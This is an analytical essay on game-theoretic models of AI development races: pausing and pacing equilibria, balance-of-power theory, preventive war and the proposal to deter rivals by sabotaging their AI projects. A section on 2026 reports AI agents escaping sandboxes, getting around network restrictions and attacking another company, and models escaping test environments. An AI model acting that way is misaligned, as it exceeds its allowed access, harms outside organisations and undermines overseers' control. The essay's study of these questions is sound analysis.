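When the hazard is 12 percent, a leader does better by slowing down, even against a rival that always races. Slowing to the speed at which safety advances costs the leader 10 percentage points of annual profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Always racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Some equilibria may still be unsafe at times, because when the firms are level, one that slows down alone doesn't avoid the hazard. Its rival takes capability past safety anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find an upper limit on the chance of a disaster by any given date that holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the result requires safety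 to advance at more than half the firms' top speed and firms to discount the future heavily.

Their strongest result for low hazards also requires firms to be impatient. At a 3 percent hazard, every equilibrium is a permanent race only if firms with the profits in the example discount the future at more than 47 percent a year. More patient firms might find arrangements other than pure racing or permanent pacing.

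Firms can also be too far ahead of safety to wait for it to catch up. At a hazard of 8 percent, two equally advanced firms that are already ahead pause if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years, and otherwise they race. At 12 percent, they will wait up to 3.9 years. A longer wait would be too dangerous and sacrifice too much growth.

Pacing mostly delays a superhuman technology. At half speed, firms that would have built it in 10 years build it in 20. Pacing would become a permanent stop only if safety research halted permanently, and the model assumes that safety keeps improving. But pacing also affects who holds the technology. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety waits. Both firms then reach the superhuman level together, with control intact. If safety is far behind, the leader keeps racing even in this equilibrium.

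Secrecy weakens pacing because a firm can build a hidden lead. Suppose models become visible, profitable and dangerous only when a firm deploys them, after a fixed lag. If a firm secretly speeds up, its rival finds out after the lag and then races too. At a hazard of 8 percent, this threat keeps both firms pacing if the lag is no longer than about eight years. The limit is two years at 6 percent and only about ten weeks at 5.1 percent. Close to the lower boundary, an ordinary delay between training a model and releasing it could therefore make pacing fail. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

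### A model in which danger never deters

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two states compete to deploy AGI. With probability *π* the deployment goes well and the leader gets a prize *V*, and otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. Deploying costs *I*, and the follower gets nothing if all goes well. The two states can then expect

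$$L = \pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I \qquad F = -(1 - \pi)D$$

With a prize of 100, a 60 percent chance of success, a disaster loss *D* of 200 and a cost of 10, leading is worth −30 and following is worth −80. Racing at an expected loss is therefore better than letting the rival win, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If the disaster is twice as bad, leading is worth −110 and following is worth −160. The difference is still 50, because the *D* terms in the two formulas cancel.

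A state prefers leading to following whenever the prize is above 17, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 150. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the size of the disaster raises the upper limit to 283, so a greater danger widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss and never deters them from deploying.

The algebra is right, but it compares only leading with following. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is much better than −30. Tan leaves this outcome out because the model begins with a race already under way and assumes the rival will advance even if the other state holds back. Although Tan describes the value of AGI as changing over time, the thresholds come from a single comparison of payoffs at the moment of deployment, which doesn't include the option of stopping and waiting to see whether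 the other state will stop too.

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike survives, and so sets the value of waiting in a standoff at about 0. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is then 150 instead of 17, and a worse disaster raises it. An AI race would work the same way if holding back led the rival to hold back too.

A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own deployment has a 60 percent chance of going well and its rival's has only a 50 percent chance. Leading then beats following by 70 instead of 50, and a worse disaster now increases the gap. This part of the argument is harder to dismiss, because each side may sincerely believe that it is the careful one.

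### A model in which states choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the harm from a disaster affects a state's choice whether to race, because its own decision to race adds to the danger. Each of two states either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. The winner causes a disaster 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning.

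The table shows the payoffs for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 0. Luck is set so that a state racing alone wins 82 percent of the time.

| Loss in a disaster | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 / 0.33 | −0.19 / −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
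| 10 | 0.50 / −0.53 | −1.04 / −1.08 | Both pause |

The results change at losses of about 1.6 and 8.9. So a mutual pause can be the only equilibrium even if the loser of the race gets nothing.

Unequal states have more trouble reaching a joint pause. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause or both race. If a disaster would mean a loss of 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The follower then endangers the leader even though the leader has paused. This can't happen between two identical firms if each stops as soon as the other does.

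Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states see losing control as increasingly harmful. These signs do show growing concern, but the result depends on how much harm a government expects from a disaster relative to the benefit of victory, and they can't show whether it thinks the harm would equal the benefit or be 10 times as large.

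Despite the word "moratorium", the mutual pause in this model still ends with one state winning, though safely. When the winner takes everything, the cautious equilibrium rules out loss of control but always leads to a dominant human holder.

The models disagree mainly about what one side can achieve by holding back:

| Model | If one side holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stops | The rival soon has reason to stop too | Both stop, if the hazard grows large enough |
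| Fudenberg and Koh, adjustable speeds | The rival catches up and may then slow down | Racing, pacing or either, depending on the hazard |
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway, with the same danger | Both race, however bad the disaster |
| Roussel and colleagues | The danger falls, even if the rival races | Racing, pausing or either, depending on the loss |

Tan blames the race on the winner taking everything. But Roussel and colleagues also assume this and still find equilibria in which rivals pause, so that assumption alone can't be enough to cause a race. Tan's conclusion also depends on assuming that the rival will go ahead regardless and that the danger is the same whoever deploys the technology.

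### If the prize comes all at once

The stopping result in *Racing to Ruin* assumes that profits change smoothly. A decisive strategic advantage would instead make the winner's payoff jump at some level. Fudenberg and Koh don't study this case, so what follows is an inference from their stopping rule.

Return to the firm at level 10 with a hazard of 0.02*t*, whose rival has just stopped. Suppose that its profits will be multiplied by some factor if it reaches a higher level first. With a discount rate of 15 percent, it should continue if the factor is larger than this:

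| Level of the jump | Chance of disaster on the way from 10 | Smallest factor that makes continuing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36% | 1.05 |
| 15 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 95% | 4.4 |

These factors are small because, just above level 10, the hazard barely exceeds the ordinary gain from progress, so even a modest bonus is enough to make going further worthwhile. World domination would presumably be worth far more than 4.4 times a company's present profits, at least to someone who wanted it.

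The first step of the proof fails with this jump. A lone firm no longer stops at 10, so a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow. The two can't stop together at 10, because each would do better to let the other stop and then continue alone. They might still stop somewhere else. If the hazard also jumped just before the prize, or the prize were far enough away, the original result could still hold.

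The problem remains even if firms don't know where the jump lies. If each year of progress brings a 1 percent chance of a tenfold increase in profits, that chance adds 0.09 to the annual gain of 0.2, and a lone firm stops at 14.5 instead of 10.

Shared danger therefore restrains rivals most effectively when being first brings only a gradual advantage, which is also when a dominant holder is least likely for other reasons. To rule out dominance in the case people worry about, the danger would have to rise faster than the prize until one rival dominates, and none of these models shows that it does.

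### What developers did in 2026

Several AI developers slowed down in 2026, though not by agreement. In July, agents from OpenAI escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

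OpenAI paused training again in September, within three months of the first pause, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On September 20, an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that OpenAI will not restart that training run. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, but not ChatGPT or the services it sells to developers.

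The same report describes a partial slowdown at Anthropic. After finding that its models had escaped from test environments in three incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

OpenAI's stated reasoning is close to the pacing model, in which firms that have got ahead of safety pause until it catches up and then go on. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to step in when capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that in September the company made resuming training depend on having more safeguards in place, and that it expected to need further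 pauses.

The pauses also involve a sacrifice, which makes them better evidence than a promise. OpenAI said that its stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Help Net Security gives an estimate that the new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

But a company might pause like this without considering what its rivals would do. An agent that attacks other organizations exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry customers and political pressure, none of which falls equally on competitors. In Tan's terms, these are private costs, which don't cancel out. Both companies also paused after incidents of their own, and there is no sign that either did so because the other had. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with a competitor's acceleration.

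The pauses are a problem for Tan's prediction that "warning shots", or disasters short of catastrophe, will change little unless they lead to new rules about liability or sharing the prize. The July attack prompted a leading developer to hold back before any such rule bound it. But two weeks is a short interruption, and Tan claims only that warning shots will not decisively change the race.

In September, Amodei publicly called for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition. Together with the January remarks, the executives' statements fit the middle region of the pacing model, where every firm would prefer a joint slowdown but none can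 bring it about alone. They don't prove that the firms are in that region, since an executive who intended to race could say the same things.

If a leader stayed paused while a rival closed the gap, that would be much stronger evidence. The pacing equilibrium requires the leader to wait like this, whereas a company that had paused only to repair its own sandbox would resume as soon as the repair was done.

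## Whether a balance of power survives a technological lead

A follower that can't match the leader's research may still resist domination by seizing some of what the leader has, or by allying with others who fear the leader. A balance of power exists when no state can overcome the rest. Models of how long such a balance lasts without an authority above the states mostly concern land and armies. Some of their assumptions may therefore fail when a technology multiplies one side's strength faster than the others can respond.

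### Fighting and producing

Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) uses "anarchy" for any system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each contender divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the fighting determines how much each holds. He finds that anarchy lasts only if fighting is not too decisive and every contender's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

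Decisiveness here is the exponent *m* in the contest function. Say one state has twice as much land as another, both spend the same fraction of their resources on their armies, and Tullock's ratio formula divides the land again after each round of fighting. The larger state's share then changes like this:

| *m* | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | 54% | 52% |
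| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

Land supports armies, so a larger army's victories affect how large its lead will be in the next round. When *m* is below 1, an army twice as large wins less than twice as much land, and its relative lead shrinks. When *m* is above 1, the lead grows with each victory. In Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), the same feedback makes a single dominant power likely in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low.

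The survival condition can fail before the stability condition does. For example, two equal states might share land worth 100, with each choosing what fraction to spend on its army based on how that choice affects the eventual division of land. At *m* = 0.5, each spends a third and has 33 left to live on. At 0.75, each spends 60 percent and has 20 left, and at 0.9 each has only 9. If a state needs 20 to survive, coexistence fails once *m* exceeds 0.75, although the division of land would remain stable up to 1.

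A technological lead can have the same effect. If one state's military spending becomes ten times as effective while *m* stays at 0.5, it ends up with 79 percent of the land. It would have had 91 percent if both states had spent equal fractions of their resources on their armies, but the weaker state spends 44 percent and the stronger one 17 percent. After military spending, the weaker state has about 11 left to live on, which is too little to survive.

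*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) describes this extra effort by the weaker side. Poorer contenders have reason to fight harder, and often improve their relative position by doing so. Suppose two sides with resources of 200 and 100 fight over everything they produce, with decisiveness *m* = 1. Each puts 75 into fighting. They use the remaining 150 for production and split the output evenly, so the side that began with half as much ends with the same income. The richer side improves its relative position only if decisiveness is high enough.

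These results depend heavily on the winner being able to take the loser's resources. If it can, fighting can restrain even a fast-growing leader. Suppose the leader's strength triples relative to the follower's between one round and the next. With equal effort and *m* = 0.5, the leader's holdings settle at three times the follower's, because each round of fighting returns part of the leader's gain to the follower. At *m* = 0.8, they settle at 81 times the follower's. If the follower can't seize anything, the ratio triples every round without limit.

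An army that captures territory gains its land and oil wells. It would have more trouble seizing trained AI models and the knowledge of how to make better ones, and a leader could destroy both before losing them. Stealing a copy is easier than conquest, but the leader keeps the original. A lead in AI therefore weakens the mechanism by which the poor catch up with the rich in these theoretical models.

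The threshold for decisiveness also depends on the assumption that each contender is unified. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) replaces unified contenders with groups whose members would each prefer that the others do the fighting. Coexistence then remains stable even when *m* is above 1, though it gradually becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. The number of groups that can coexist falls as fighting becomes more decisive and rises as it becomes more costly.

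Coexistence can also break down without conquest. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that when victory depends on the difference between the two sides' forces, there is a single Nash equilibrium, which may be peace, submission, insurgency or war. Because there is only one equilibrium, whether one side submits depends entirely on the two sides' initial resources and technology. In this model, advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict and less often end it.

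### Coalitions against the strongest

With only two sides, nobody can help the weaker one. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, study systems with more states. They call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter and requires that the distribution of wealth and power change only because some economies grow faster than others. The book's chapter *System stability and the balance of power* opens with political scientist Quincy Wright's 1942 definition, in which any aggressor expects to meet "an invincible combination of the others".

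Balance-of-power theory needs to explain why states would combine against a would-be conqueror when each would also like to share in the conquest. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, explain this by assuming that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they drop the assumption that agreements are enforced from outside, so states keep an agreement only while it suits them.

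Three states are enough to see how this can work. Let A have resources of 45, B 35 and C 20, and assume that the side with more resources always wins and takes everything, at no cost. Any two of them can defeat the third. Suppose A and B plan to divide C:

1. If A ends up with more than 50, it can conquer B next. A promise to spare B would be worthless, since nobody could enforce it. B will therefore let A gain at most 5.
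2. C can offer A the same 5 to leave it alone. A accepts, because it gets just as much without a war.
3. The states now have 50, 35 and 15. If A attacks C, B must help C, because otherwise A will be strong enough to destroy B. Together B and C have 50, so A can't win.
4. If B attacks C, C can surrender some of its land to A. C is losing everything anyway, and A would then have more than half and could conquer B. B therefore doesn't attack.

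Once A has exactly half, no state can gain by attacking. C survives by giving up a quarter of its resources, and no state has to be generous or trust another.

This example assumes the most decisive kind of fighting, in which the stronger side takes everything, as in the contest function when *m* grows without limit. Two unequal states would never coexist under that rule, but three can because the potential victims combine their forces. High decisiveness therefore doesn't rule out a balance of power as long as coalitions can form.

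But the total in the example is fixed at 100. In the original position, A has 45 and B and C have 55 together, so A needs to grow only about 22 percent relative to the others to match their combined strength. If it grows 3 percent a year faster than they do, this takes nearly seven years. If its strength doubles every year while theirs stays the same, it takes three and a half months.

Growth also makes C's transfer to A a mistake. Without growth, bringing A up to exactly half freezes the system. If A is growing faster than the others, it immediately passes half and can conquer them both. B and C would do better to attack A while they still have 55 against its 45. This is one reason a theory with unequal growth also has to cover preventive war, as Ordeshook, Niou and Rose's does.

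Unequal growth would not matter if the others could copy each advance quickly. Suppose A's strength doubles every year, and B and C match each advance after a delay. A's relative strength then rises only by what it gains during the delay. With a delay of three months, A is 19 percent stronger relative to the others than it was at the start, and B and C can still defeat it together. With a delay of four months, it is 26 percent stronger, and they no longer can. So a coalition can remain strong enough to defeat A however much A grows, provided the delay is short enough. How short depends on the speed of growth and on how closely matched the two sides were to begin with.

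These calculations assume that B and C act as one as soon as they need to. Real allies have to agree on the danger, how to share the burden and when to act. A leader that develops its technology in secret may pass the halfway point before they begin to negotiate.

### Outsiders and the long run

*Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) models a long history of wars and revolts in which two societies with the same technology contend over two units of land. In a balance of power each holds one unit, and in a hegemony one holds both. From time to time a group gets a chance to start a conflict, either to conquer its neighbour or to throw off an occupier. It usually declines because all-out conflict brings heavy losses, but occasionally its circumstances make fighting attractive.

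The balance of power between two societies depends partly on outsiders, which are states or peoples that can interfere with the two societies but that neither can easily reach. England was one during the long struggle between France and the German powers. Outsiders help rebels against a hegemon and hinder a state that tries to become one. In the last major battle of the American Revolution, for example, 8,000 French soldiers and a French fleet supported 11,000 Americans. When Napoleon marched on Moscow in 1812, Wellington invaded French-dominated Spain.

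The system spends most of its time as a hegemony if outsiders are weak and as a balance of power if they are strong. Small differences in strength can have large effects because the groups rarely choose to fight. Suppose military elites run both societies, and in an all-out fight rebels would succeed 50 percent of the time and an attacker in a balance 30 percent. If the parameter that makes strong temptations rare is 20, revolts against a hegemon start about 55 times as often as attacks on a neighbour. If outsiders weaken until rebels would succeed 30 percent of the time and attackers 50 percent, attacks become about 55 times as common as revolts.

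What kind of society survives depends on who profits from conquest. In an "extractive" society, the military elite rules and takes a lot from the commercial elite, while in an "inclusive" one, the commercial elite rules and gives up less. Suppose the commercial elite pays 1 per unit of land in an extractive society, 0.2 in an inclusive one, and always 1 on occupied land. An inclusive conqueror's commercial elite pays 0.2 whether or not it keeps the occupied land, so it has no reason to resist a revolt, while the rebels can cut their own payment from 1 to 0.2. In an extractive hegemony, the conqueror's military elite collects 2, half of it from the occupied land, and would lose that half if a revolt succeeded, so it fights hard.

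Fortifications protect even occupiers who make little effort. Effective fortifications and strong outsiders usually lead to a balance between extractive societies. If fortifications work poorly, inclusive hegemonies collapse so quickly that a balance between inclusive societies can last instead, provided those societies are inclusive enough that their commercial elites want to defend them.

Levine and Modica use this to explain why Europe, China and India developed differently. They argue that Europe had strong outsiders and cannon made its walls less useful, so relatively inclusive states survived side by side. Genghis Khan's conquests weakened the outsiders around China, which became an extractive hegemony. India had strong outsiders but lacked modern siege weapons until the British arrived, and it remained divided among extractive states. Three regions are few cases for a theory with two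 main variables, and historians could disagree about which outsiders were strong.

Their claim that a balance of power is not the natural result of military competition matters more for a technology race. They argue that without something like geographical barriers, competition tends towards hegemony even under mild assumptions. Their historical data also contradict the idea that a balance is normal, and they report that Wohlforth and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2007 using data from much earlier periods. In a model they cite by Bilancini and colleagues, a balance lasts only if weaker groups are the ones likely to start conflicts. In another, by Dziubiński and colleagues, a technology of war that rewards the rich leads to incessant fighting and then hegemony.

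In Levine and Modica's model, a hegemon can arise even when outsiders are strong. The model has only one equilibrium, in which balance and hegemony both recur forever, and outsiders affect only how much time the system spends in each. No hegemony is permanent, because every revolt in the model has some chance of success however hard the occupier fights.

A superhuman technology might remove that chance. If it let a hegemon detect and defeat every revolt, the first hegemony to acquire it would be permanent. Since hegemonies keep recurring in this model, strong outsiders would then only delay the permanent one, though the delay could be very long.

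A large technological lead makes two more of the model's assumptions doubtful. The first is that the contending societies have the same technology, which a leader wants to prevent. The second is that outsiders are hard to reach, which also depends on technology. Levine and Modica point out that the English Channel didn't stop the Romans under Julius Caesar, but after 1400 naval technology made it much easier for England to intervene on the continent than for continental powers to invade England. A leader with superhuman technology might be able to reach everyone. Nuclear weapons could still protect some outsiders, as Winter-Levy argued about Russia and North Korea, unless the leader found a way to disable the weapons.

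### How many strong holders a balance needs

The most promising basis for a balance is that several competitors have the technology and are about equally strong. How many it takes depends on how decisive fighting is. Suppose the technology makes its holders ten times as strong, and return to the three states with 45, 35 and 20:

| Who has the technology | Strength of A, B and C | Can B and C together stop A? |
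|---|---|---|
| A | 450, 35, 20 | No |
| A and B | 450, 350, 20 | No |
| A, B and C | 450, 350, 200 | Yes |

The second row shows that two rival holders of the technology may not balance each other. Before the technology existed, C could make up the difference between A and B. Now that difference is 100, and C's 20 is too small to cover it. If B had 440 instead, C could make up the difference again, so a weak state without the technology can still matter when the two leaders are almost level.

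Two holders may be enough for a balance of power when the stronger side does not take everything. At *m* = 0.5, strengths of 450 and 350 give the stronger side, A, only 53 percent. Two nearly equal powers can therefore coexist if defence is strong or conquest yields little, but a third comparable power adds protection that doesn't depend on either condition.

Competitors that start out equal may also become unequal. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models families within a society who inherit power, invest in more of it and compete for resources. Their chances of winning depend on differences in power, and investing faster costs disproportionately more. Depending on how power is distributed at the start, all the families may end up with equal power, a few may share it equally, or one may hold it all.

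Close rivals compete hardest and those far behind try less hard, as in Harris and Vickers's model of uncertain races. In Papazyan's contest function, a little extra power is worth almost three times as much when two players are evenly matched as when one has a 90 percent chance of winning.

Having more players doesn't make equality safer. Each of ten equal players has a 10 percent chance of winning, and gains about a third as much from a little extra power as each of two equal players would. Papazyan finds that competition tends to preserve equality in small societies, but in sufficiently large ones power always ends up with one or a few players. If the same holds for states or AI companies, a race with many competitors could settle into a balance among a few powerful ones. But dominance by one player is also stable in this model, and a competitor that starts far enough ahead will reach it.

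Papazyan's players care only about the period in which they live. He says the main results survive if they look ahead moderately, but change if they are very patient. Rivals who see the race as a contest for permanent domination have strong reasons to be patient, because a state that falls behind would lose more than the next period's resources. They may keep investing even when they are so far behind that his players would have given up.

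## Preventive attack and sabotage against the leader

A state that expects to lose a technology race for good can attack the leader or sabotage its project while it still has the strength, as well as investing more or looking for allies. The closer the leader comes to dominance, the more reason everyone else has to intervene. This does not necessarily rule out dominance, because the success of intervention depends mostly on how fast the leader is pulling ahead and whether the follower notices.

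### Why a declining state may not wait

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always some division both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational states fight anyway. One reason is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a side that will be stronger later can't bind itself to honour it.

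Suppose a leader and a follower share an income of 1 per period, and each values income 10 percent less for each period of delay. All present and future income is then worth 10. The follower would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but the leader's new technology will cut that chance to 20 percent from next period on. The winner takes all the income except a share *d*, which the war permanently destroys.

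Fighting now is worth 6(1 − *d*) to the follower. If it waits, it can at best receive all of this period's income, which is 1. After that, the leader has no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting, which will be worth 2(1 − *d*) next period and so 1.8(1 − *d*) today. The follower therefore attacks if

$$6(1 - d) > 1 + 1.8(1 - d)$$

This holds unless war destroys more than about 76 percent of the income.

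If war destroys 30 percent of the income, it gives the follower 4.2 and the leader 2.8. Both would prefer to share the income equally forever, which would give each of them 5. But next period the leader could cut the follower's future income to a total value of 1.4, and the follower would have to accept. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.26 to the follower, less than the 4.2 it gets from war, so it attacks.

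The speed of the decline matters more than its size. The table again starts with a 60 percent chance of victory for the follower.

| Fall in the follower's chance of victory | The follower attacks if war destroys less than |
|---|---|
| 40 points in one period | 76% |
| 10 points a period | 33% |
| 5 points a period | 5% |
| 4 points a period | It never attacks |

If the follower's chance of winning a war falls by 4 points a period to zero, the follower ends up helpless, but it would never have done better by fighting. The leader can keep it from attacking by giving it a share of current income. If war destroys 30 percent, this share starts at about 67 percent and shrinks to nothing as the follower weakens. So the threat of preventive war can stop a sudden bid for dominance, but a leader that grows slowly and makes concessions can become dominant without a fight. An economic lead that builds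 up over decades might be an example.

Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism operates when striking first brings an advantage, and when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich. AI also affects future bargaining power. A leader could try to reassure a follower by sharing its chips or models, but these would make the follower stronger in every later negotiation, so the leader may be the one afraid to make the deal.

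In the late 1940s, the United States had reason to expect that its atomic monopoly would end, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union. The Harmon committee's doubt that bombing would make the Soviets capitulate may be part of the reason, since a state gains little by fighting early if it still would not win.

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising state prefers peace because its relative power will increase if it waits. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. A leader in an AI race might also strike first if it expected its rivals to sabotage it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that private information and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before advanced AI arrives.

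### What a follower would lose

Fearon himself is much less worried. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end the ability of nuclear-armed states to destroy each other's cities. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so even a superhuman system could not reliably calculate the odds of success. He thinks a complete missile defence would be harder still. AGI might help its owner defeat a state without nuclear weapons, or take marginal territory from one that has them, but not conquer a nuclear power.

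If he is right, a nuclear-armed follower can keep much of what it has without fighting. Suppose its weapons guarantee it half of all income from next period on. Waiting can then be worth as much as 5.5, and the follower would attack only if war destroyed less than about 8 percent of the income, which is hard to imagine in a war between nuclear powers.

The follower's decision, however, depends on whether it *believes* its weapons will keep working. Karl Mueller makes this point in another chapter of the same volume: fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. In the example, suppose the follower thinks the leader may be about to neutralize its weapons, which would return it to the 20 percent chance of victory. If war destroys 30 percent of the income, the follower attacks when it thinks this is more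 than 40 percent likely. If war destroys 70 percent, it has to be more than 93 percent sure. Sabotage seems less destructive than war, so a follower might try it on weaker evidence.

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that most of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because it makes rivals cut corners on safety and security. The commitment problem also supports Brundage on speed, since a faster shift in power leaves less time to compensate the follower. Kreps's case for transparency is stronger than her case for speed, because transparency would make a false alarm less likely at any pace.

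### A standoff based on sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the motive for preventive attack into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals disable the project, which they could do through covert interference or, as a last resort, physical attack. The proposal is meant to deter states from trying because they all expect this response.

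The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the threat here is of preventive action rather than retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this threat with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. One capable rival is enough to carry out the threat, and the target need not know who was responsible.

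In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney write that the proposal assumes the first state with superintelligence could use it to build still more powerful AI and improve its cyber offence and defence, and so dominate the world. They question whether any state could get that far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automating AI research might speed it up enough for one state to leave its rivals far behind.

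Even if winning the race would bring dominance, rivals must be able to see the project, damage it, make a credible threat and recognize the dangerous moment in time to act for the standoff to hold.

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Mistakes are likely even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 in 100 large projects are real bids for dominance, and spies identify 90 percent of these but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. On average, they will flag 14 projects per 100, and more than 9 of those will be harmless.

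Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause premature attacks, but say that this problem comes with any race to superintelligence and not from their proposal, which would add inspections and other ways to verify what rivals are doing. This is a fair reply if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it means that the more stable version of the standoff needs some of the cooperation it is supposed to produce.

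A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of attack isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China has an adequate means of carrying it out short of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think advanced AI projects are vulnerable because they need enormous, conspicuous facilities and equipment from fragile supply chains, and because protecting all this would slow a project considerably. The value of an attack depends largely on how long the damage would last, since a state that loses a building but keeps its researchers, their ideas and its trained models may be able to try again quite soon.

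They also advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller give the United States nearly the opposite advice, recommending that it make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Counters and project protection affect the commitment problem differently. If counters raise the follower's chance of victory next period from 20 to 50 percent, the follower attacks only if war destroys less than 33 percent of the income, rather than less than 76 percent. But a leader that protects its own project may convince the follower that this is the last chance to intervene.

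Mueller's chapter also discusses averting an attack by threatening retaliation or offering inducements, such as sharing technology. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. This uncertainty makes it easier to threaten sabotage and to attempt it without good reason.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival disables it, so it might as well continue. Suppose a state's present position is worth 1 and dominance is worth 10, and sabotage works 90 percent of the time, leaving the state where it started. Racing is then worth 1.9 on average, so the threat of sabotage doesn't deter the state. To deter it, successful sabotage would also have to destroy everything the state has now. If sabotage worked 99 percent of the time, destroying about 9 percent of the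 state's present position would be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even when it doesn't deter, because it forces the racing state to spend money on protection and each intervention shows that its rivals are prepared to go further. This may be true, but a state that has to keep attacking its rival's projects is no longer deterring that rival.

The follower must also be willing to act. Suppose it values the present balance at 5 and a war at 0.5, and sabotage always works but may start a war. If doing nothing would leave it dominated, which it values at 0, it should sabotage the project however high the risk of war. If doing nothing would still leave it with 4 because it has nuclear weapons, it should sabotage the project only when that risk is below about 22 percent. Anyone persuaded by Fearon's chapter should therefore find the threat less believable as well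 as less necessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals should intervene when AI research becomes fully autonomous. David Abecassis objects that such research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that better transparency would let states agree on earlier thresholds.

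They add that a threshold can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. But a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually, which is harder to notice than the failure of a national power grid.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim the standoff is safe or permanent. They accept that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They hope deterrence will hold for some years, until states can replace it with something more stable.

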